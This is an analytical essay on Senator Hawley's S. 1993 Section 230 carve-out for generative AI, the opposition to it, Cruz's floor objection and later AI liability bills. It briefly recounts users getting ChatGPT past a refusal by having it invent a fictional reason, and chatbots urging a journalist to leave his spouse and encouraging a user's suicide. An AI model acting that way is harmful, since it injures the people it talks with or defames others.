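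Even without immunity, the platform could still win the case. The victim would have to show that the platform itself published the lies and was at fault, which is difficult if nobody there knew what the lyrics said. A claim that the platform had assisted the musician would face further limits. In Fortune (2023), Wyden and Cox pointed to two cases in which the Supreme Court had unanimously refused to hold Google and Twitter responsible for aiding terrorism by unknowingly hosting ISIS videos. That protection came from the law on aiding and abetting, which S. 1993 would not change. The letter's claim that the bill would expose the toolmaker "to litigation" is therefore well supported, but its claim of "crushing liability" is less so.

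They found it "still more perverse" that someone could manipulate ChatGPT into producing a libel, repost it and keep Section 230 protection while OpenAI faced a lawsuit. The bill does create this mismatch between providers and users, but the example is a poor one because subsection (c)(1) protects a user only for information from somebody else. A person who manipulates a chatbot into defaming a neighbour is at least partly responsible for creating the libel. Miers's own theory about prompts leads to the same conclusion.

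A stranger who reposted the libel would have a better claim to protection. But under existing law, someone who reposts a defamatory newspaper article can already rely on Section 230, while the newspaper cannot. The outcome is odd only if the AI company is not the real source of the libel, and the signers had declined to say whether it is. Schruers's warning that the bill "could immunize bad actors" is also misplaced, since any immunity for users comes from the 1996 law.

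The letter cites R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, which had made a related argument a few days earlier. In it, Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann described asking ChatGPT for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. ChatGPT refused. When they told it to assume that Danza hated puppies and to make up a reason, it invented an allergy and added that this was "entirely a work of fiction". They wrote that a user could cut out the disclaimers and post the rest, and that S. 1993 would make OpenAI liable for it. They concluded that AI companies "could not operate at all".

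OpenAI would have strong defences in that case without Section 230. The user asked for fiction, knew it was fiction, and alone removed the warnings. A false claim that someone is allergic to puppies would also hardly damage their reputation. In *Walters*, ChatGPT's warnings about errors helped OpenAI win without the statute. The larger prediction has not held up well either, because AI companies have kept operating while mostly defending themselves on other grounds. But those companies are large, so their survival is little evidence that a small developer could afford the same lawsuits.

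### State law and content moderation

The signers' first speech objection concerned state law. Section 230 gives online services one national rule, but S. 1993 would let states apply their own civil and criminal laws whenever the AI condition was met. The letter's example is a March 2023 bill from the Texas House of Representatives that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs. The bill would also have made online services civilly liable for letting Texans see material that helps people obtain the drugs or an elective abortion. Texas did not enact it, and the signers said Section 230 would have blocked its enforcement anyway. They argued that under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against any service that gave its users generative AI tools or moderated content with them.

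They were right that the bill would let state law apply, since it expressly covers claims and charges under "Federal or State law", but they again overstated how often this would happen. If a woman described on a forum how she had obtained the pills, the forum would not lose its immunity just because it offered an AI writing tool that she had not used. The forum would be more exposed to liability if it had used a generative model to screen her post, because Texas could then argue that the decision to leave the post up involved AI.

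The carve-out would clearly apply to a chatbot's answer to a question about the pills. But if Perault and Cox are right, Section 230 does not protect such an answer now. The company's main defence would be the First Amendment, and a law against truthful information about a medicine would be vulnerable to that defence. The signers' best reply is that a constitutional defence takes longer and is less certain than Section 230, so a cautious company might block the subject. Cohn expected states to use the bill against LGBTQ content and "hate speech" too, so politicians in both parties would have a use for it.

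The moderation objection has more support in the text. The signers say most lawsuits over moderation are dismissed under (c)(1). S. 1993 would remove that defence when a generative model had flagged the post, even if the model produced only a yes or no. *Ryan v. X Corp.* later showed that this was a practical concern.

The signers' second example was OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to improve its content policies. Staff gave the model a draft policy and sample posts, studied the labels and reasons it produced, and clarified the policy's wording until the results were satisfactory. The signers suggested that because of this process alone, OpenAI might lose (c)(1) protection in a later lawsuit over a removal. If a human moderator removed the post, the link to GPT-4 would be remote, but because "involves" has no threshold, a court could not easily decide whether the link was too remote to count.

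Platforms would still have the good-faith defence in (c)(2)(A). The signers said that good faith depends so heavily on facts that platforms could no longer win these cases at the outset, and they doubted that anyone could establish the good faith of an AI. The doubt about AI is easy to answer. The statute protects the provider's action, so a court would look at why the company adopted its rules and used the model. The concern about early wins is more serious but overstated, since a judge could still dismiss a complaint that gave no reason to suspect bad faith. Anyone suing over a removed post would also need a valid claim, and the platform could argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of what to publish.

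Because (c)(2)(A) does not cover posts that the model missed, a platform that screened with AI could face more claims over what it left up than one that did not screen at all. S. 1993 would thus partly restore the Prodigy ruling's penalty on moderation for platforms that moderate with AI.

### What a narrower bill could fix

Congress could meet most of the objections about breadth by limiting the carve-out to claims in which the service's own AI generated the part of the content that made it unlawful. The musician's platform would then keep its defence, as would a forum that offers autocomplete or uses a model to moderate, but a company whose chatbot invented an accusation would lose it. Cox and EFF think the law already means something close to this, so the main effect would be that plaintiffs no longer had to argue the point.

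A commentary in Above the Law found "no limiting principle" that separates generative output from the automatic search summaries that courts already protect. EFF's distinction supplies one, because a court can ask whether the harmful statement was already in the source or the AI made it up. But a judge often cannot compare the output with its sources from the complaint alone, so the objection about litigation costs would still apply to a narrower draft. GZERO Media noted that many AI companies had already responded to public criticism by restricting what their tools would produce, and lawsuits would add to that pressure.

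State law is harder to address through drafting. Defamation is a matter of state law, so a carve-out limited to federal claims would do little for the deepfake victims in the sponsors' press release. Congress could instead name the state claims it wanted to allow, such as defamation and fraud. That would exclude a law like the Texas bill, though services would still face each state's version of the listed claims.

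Redrafting the bill would not satisfy those who want Congress to wait for the courts. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, one witness argued for acting first. The witness agreed that the statute does not cover the output of ChatGPT or Claude, but feared that lower courts would follow *Zeran* and extend immunity further than the text permits. Correcting that mistake, the witness said, could take another generation. Rulings since 2023 have so far given this fear little support, and *Bouck* is evidence against it, but no appeals court has settled the matter.

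Chamber of Progress would probably have opposed a narrower bill if it still held toolmakers liable for their customers' misuse. The FTC proposal covered companies with "reason to know" that someone would use their product for unlawful impersonation. Miers objected that a fraudster could turn a Benjamin Franklin model built for teaching history into a fake Joe Biden, and that the FTC might say every developer involved should have foreseen it. She wanted liability only for companies that materially contributed to a fraud and had actual knowledge of it. In *Senators Introduce the NO FAKES Act* (2024), Chamber of Progress' statement on a bill about digital replicas of real people, the group's Todd O'Boyle compared such liability to "cracking down on pen manufacturers" to stop forged signatures.

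A White House framework for AI legislation has since taken up the same principle. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, the framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The framework and the pen comparison fit the case of the musician, who wrote the lies and used the tool to sing them, but not *Walters*, in which ChatGPT supplied the accusation.

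## The failed Senate request and later bills

### How one senator can stop a bill

Hawley tried to pass S. 1993 by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. *Disposition of Measures in the Senate without a Roll Call Vote* (Heitshusen and Rybicki, 2010) found that an average of 93% of the measures the Senate approved in the ten Congresses from 1989 to 2008 passed without a roll call vote. That count includes simple resolutions, which never become law, so it does not show how often the Senate passes substantial bills this way.

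Party leaders usually check for objections first, through a system called the hotline. Every Senate office has a telephone line for recorded messages from the Democratic and Republican cloakrooms, the offices that handle each party's floor business. The cloakrooms identify the measure and ask any senator who opposes passing it without debate to contact them. If nobody does, the measure is "cleared", and the majority leader or a stand-in can pass it on the floor within minutes. Sponsors often request the message and negotiate changes privately with colleagues who have doubts.

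S. 1993 had been with the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction, so Hawley also needed the Senate to discharge it, or take it away from the committee. The Senate can do this by unanimous consent too, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* describes it as a regular practice for noncontroversial bills. A single objection defeats the request, according to the Senate glossary's entry on *unanimous consent*. A senator who expects an objection can still make the request, which forces the opponent to object in public.

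Reports of Hawley's plans came mainly from Techdirt, whose affiliated think tank, the Copia Institute, signed the coalition letter. In an article that Above the Law republished, Techdirt said it had heard "lots of buzz" that Hawley would hotline the bill within a day or so. Its *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* later described rumours of two attempts planned for the week before the letter. Its *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* expected a request at 5:30 pm on Tuesday 12 December, but Hawley made it on Wednesday. Neither he nor Cruz mentioned a hotline on the floor, so it is unclear whether the leaders ever sent the hotline message or whether anyone had objected privately.

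### The exchange of 13 December

The Senate was considering the annual defence bill that day, so the exchange appears in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), on pages S5931 to S5933. Hawley began by asking whether the largest technology companies would remain the only ones "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do". Section 230 has never given companies complete immunity, and it also protects smaller companies.

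Hawley described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married journalist that he was not in love and should leave his spouse. Another chatbot had asked a user, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?" The user killed himself. Hawley also described companies using children's images to create deepfakes. He said that 58% of kids had used generative AI in the previous year and that almost 30% had used it to deal with anxiety or mental health issues.

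The Bing example is weak support for the bill. Techdirt pointed out that the journalist, Kevin Roose of the New York Times, had repeatedly pushed the chatbot towards such answers, and asked what he could have sued Microsoft for. The suicide and deepfake examples are more serious, but no court had decided, as Hawley claimed, that parents could do nothing in court if a chatbot gave their child advice about suicide. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI later survived a motion to dismiss and ended in a settlement, without any change to Section 230.

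Hawley's best political argument was the companies' own testimony. He said he had asked every company witness at that year's Judiciary Committee hearings whether Section 230 covered their AI. "They all said no," he said, and he proposed to test that. Altman had been more tentative in May, saying he did not think OpenAI was claiming the protection.

Hawley then asked for unanimous consent to take S. 1993 out of the Commerce Committee, treat it as read a third time, and pass it immediately, with no reconsideration.

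Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, said he shared Hawley's anger at "Big Tech" but had procedural and substantive concerns about the bill. It had received no debate or testimony, and the committee had not met to amend it and vote on it. He said the committee had a strong tradition of passing legislation and had already approved 22 bills in that Congress, but that rushing this one risked unintended consequences.

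Cruz worried that the bill could threaten the United States' lead in AI. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over twice the total for the rest of the world and more than 14 times the figure for Chinese companies. He did not estimate how much investment the bill would put at risk.

Cruz contrasted S. 1993 with the Stop Enabling Sex Trafficking Act, the 2017 bill behind the sex trafficking exception that Congress added to Section 230 the following year. That bill had 70 Senate cosponsors, including him, and after extensive committee debate it passed the Senate with two votes against. He thought S. 1993 was not the right solution, and his objection ended the request.

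Hawley recalled Cruz telling a Judiciary Committee hearing that Congress could let people "have their day in court" instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate technology companies. He asked Cruz why AI should be different.

Cruz said he was "quite open" to using liability against Big Tech, but "in a focused and targeted way". He did not think it prudent to let trial lawyers "sue the living daylights out of every technology company for AI". He said liability should change the behaviour that harms children and other consumers without damaging American technology as a whole.

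Hawley replied that he wanted technology companies to face the same rules as everyone else, not stricter ones. He said Johnson & Johnson had stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued, and that parents should also be able to sue AI companies, though they might not win.

S. 1993 would not have given trial lawyers any new claims to bring, but Cruz was right that it was far less targeted than the sex trafficking exception. His answer on why AI deserved more caution than social media was weaker because it relied on the industry's economic importance, which has little bearing on whether an injured person should be able to sue.

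Hawley also complained that users could not sue social media companies for censoring them in breach of the companies' own terms of service. His bill would have done little to change that, because it did not cover removals made without generative AI and it kept the good-faith defence for removing content.

### Press accounts of a vote

Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote. Cruz objected and no vote took place, but some reports described his objection as a decision by the whole Senate. Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*, a Daily Caller News Foundation story, wrote that the Senate "shot down" the bill, though the story later explains that the request could succeed only if nobody objected. Tech Policy Press' legislative tracker, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, describes a motion "to force a vote" that the Senate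 rejected.

Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported this correctly, as did the release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). There was no roll call, so the exchange shows the positions of only Hawley and Cruz, both Republicans. Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* reported that Cruz was the only member to object on the floor, but the other 98 senators did not necessarily support the bill, because one objection was enough to block the request.

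Communications Daily also applied Cruz's remark about trial lawyers to social media harms, but he was talking about AI. He had just said that he was open to using liability against Big Tech.

### Cruz's reasons and the coalition's

Cruz and the signers of the coalition letter both wanted a narrower approach and worried about American innovation. The signers said the bill would cut short "an important public policy debate", and Cruz said the debate had not begun. Cruz also warned that repealing Section 230 would increase censorship. Techdirt called most of his reasoning misleading but agreed on this point, because a service that could face an expensive lawsuit over a user's post has a reason to take the post down.

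Cruz and the letter's signers disagreed about what should replace the current law. Cruz thought Section 230 was too broad and wanted companies to lose their immunity when they censored users. The signers wanted to protect moderation, and one of their main complaints about S. 1993 was that it would expose platforms that moderate with AI to liability. Cruz's idea could expose platforms to liability for moderating by any method. Techdirt considered it unconstitutional because it would pressure websites to carry speech they did not want. Cruz did not use the letter's more detailed arguments about autocorrect, state abortion laws or the musician with the synthetic voice.

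No public evidence shows that the letter influenced Cruz's objection. He never mentioned it, and it was addressed to Schumer and McConnell. The week before he objected, and before the date on the letter, Techdirt had heard that either Cruz or Senator Rand Paul might object and that no Democrat was interested in doing so. Cruz also had an obvious reason to object, because Hawley was asking the Senate to bypass the committee on which Cruz was the senior Republican. This does not rule out private lobbying by Chamber of Progress or another signer, but the timing and the overlap in their arguments are not enough to credit the letter with stopping the bill.

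### The end of S. 1993

After Cruz objected, the bill stayed in the Commerce Committee, and Hawley could have repeated his request. He was still promoting the bill at a Senate hearing five weeks later, according to his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves* (2024). The committee never acted on it. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill as dead, with its referral to the committee on 14 June 2023 as the last action. Bills expire at the end of a two-year Congress, so this one lapsed in January 2025. No bill of the same name appears to have followed it.

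In May 2024, Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed repealing all of Section 230 at the end of 2025 unless Congress acted first. Chamber of Progress called Section 230 critical to the survival of small sites, from niche blogs to community newspapers, and cited its own report on the subject. Kovacevich compared the proposal to the national debt limit, whose forced deadlines, he said, had put the country "on the brink of default" without reducing the debt. He said lawmakers who thought the law needed amending should propose an amendment.

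Kovacevich objected to setting a deadline without a replacement, which is a narrower position than defending every part of Section 230, and left room for a specific reform. Chamber of Progress had also opposed S. 1993, which was a specific amendment, but on the ground that it was badly drafted and premature. Congress did not adopt the 2025 deadline.

### The AI LEAD Act and the March 2026 hearing

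Hawley's next major proposal on AI liability was S. 2937, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which he introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on 29 September 2025. Unlike S. 1993, which would only have removed a defence, the bill would create a claim by treating AI systems as products and letting individuals, classes of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court.

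A developer could be liable on four grounds:

- **Design.** It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system. The victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
- **Warnings.** It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings. The victim would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.
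- **Warranty.** The system did not live up to an express promise.
- **Defect.** The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The developer would be liable for this even if it had taken all possible care.

In each case the failure or defect would also have to cause the harm, which could be physical, financial, reputational or psychological. A company that deploys someone else's system would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use contract terms to escape liability under the bill, and states could adopt stronger protections. Unlike S. 1993, the bill has a clause applying it to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm.

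The defect rule conflicts with the test Chamber of Progress urged on the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, which required material contribution and actual knowledge. Under the defect rule, foreseeable misuse could be enough for liability if the product was defective. A search found no statement from the group on this bill, so its opposition is only a reasonable guess. The group had openly criticised another Hawley and Durbin bill, the STOP CSAM Act, which the two senators have since reintroduced. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the STOP CSAM Act passed the committee unanimously and was awaiting floor action.

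The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230, so a developer could still argue that subsection (c)(1) bars a claim that treats it as the publisher of another person's words. That argument would be harder to make against a claim about the product's design. The sponsors seem to have had this in mind, since the bill's findings say it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech".

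Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, testified at a Commerce Committee hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026. He feared that courts would mistakenly extend the immunity to chatbots. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) urged Congress to pass "legislation introduced by Senators Hawley and Durbin" that would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. He did not name the bill. The AI LEAD Act is the closest match by sponsor, but it contains no such clarification. S. 1993 fits his description better, but Hawley's partner on that bill was Blumenthal, and it had expired more than a year earlier. Carson probably meant the AI LEAD Act and misdescribed it, though he may have been thinking of the older bill.

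Carson based his reading of Section 230 on the company's control over its model. The company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs. He accepted that a platform might keep its protection when it merely hosts something a user made with AI. He also suggested that a federal framework could require AI companies to carry liability insurance, priced by a system's capability and risk. The insurance would compensate victims and make risky systems more expensive to run.

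Cruz had complained in 2023 that no witness had testified about S. 1993. He now chaired the committee that heard this testimony. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* reported that he was planning a bill to stop government agencies from pressing platforms to remove users' speech. His 2023 idea would have penalised the companies rather than restrained officials.

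### Repeal proposals and newer AI bills

Two Senate proposals would go much further than S. 1993 by repealing Section 230 for everyone. Sen. Dick Durbin's office (2025) announced that he and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had introduced one of them, the Sunset Section 230 Act, in December 2025. It would end Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in 2026 that Durbin and Hawley had joined survivors of online sexual exploitation at the Capitol to campaign against the immunity. The sunset bill had not reached the floor.

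On the day of Carson's testimony, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released the other proposal, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. It too would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Its liability rules closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, with claims for negligence, defects and broken warranties. It would add a duty of care for chatbots and fines of up to $100,000 for each offence where a chatbot solicits a minor for sexually explicit conduct or encourages self-harm. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm described it on 20 March.

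Kovacevich's 2024 complaint about a deadline without a replacement would fit the Durbin and Graham bill well, but Blackburn's draft less well, because she would replace the immunity with new duties and liabilities. Her draft includes the NO FAKES Act, the digital replica bill that Chamber of Progress criticised in 2024 with its comparison to pen manufacturers. That criticism addressed an earlier text of one part of her draft, so it does not establish the group's view of the whole package.

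Hawley has made more progress with direct rules for chatbots. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved his GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, his office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. It addresses some of the harms Hawley described on the Senate floor in 2023, but with specific prohibitions instead of a general exception to Section 230. Both the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act went to Judiciary instead of Commerce.

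A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That could cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. This kind of harm has little to do with publishing, and Section 230 would rarely shield developers from liability for it anyway. The draft has one Republican backer and would not override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and as of 4 December 2026 Congress had not enacted it.
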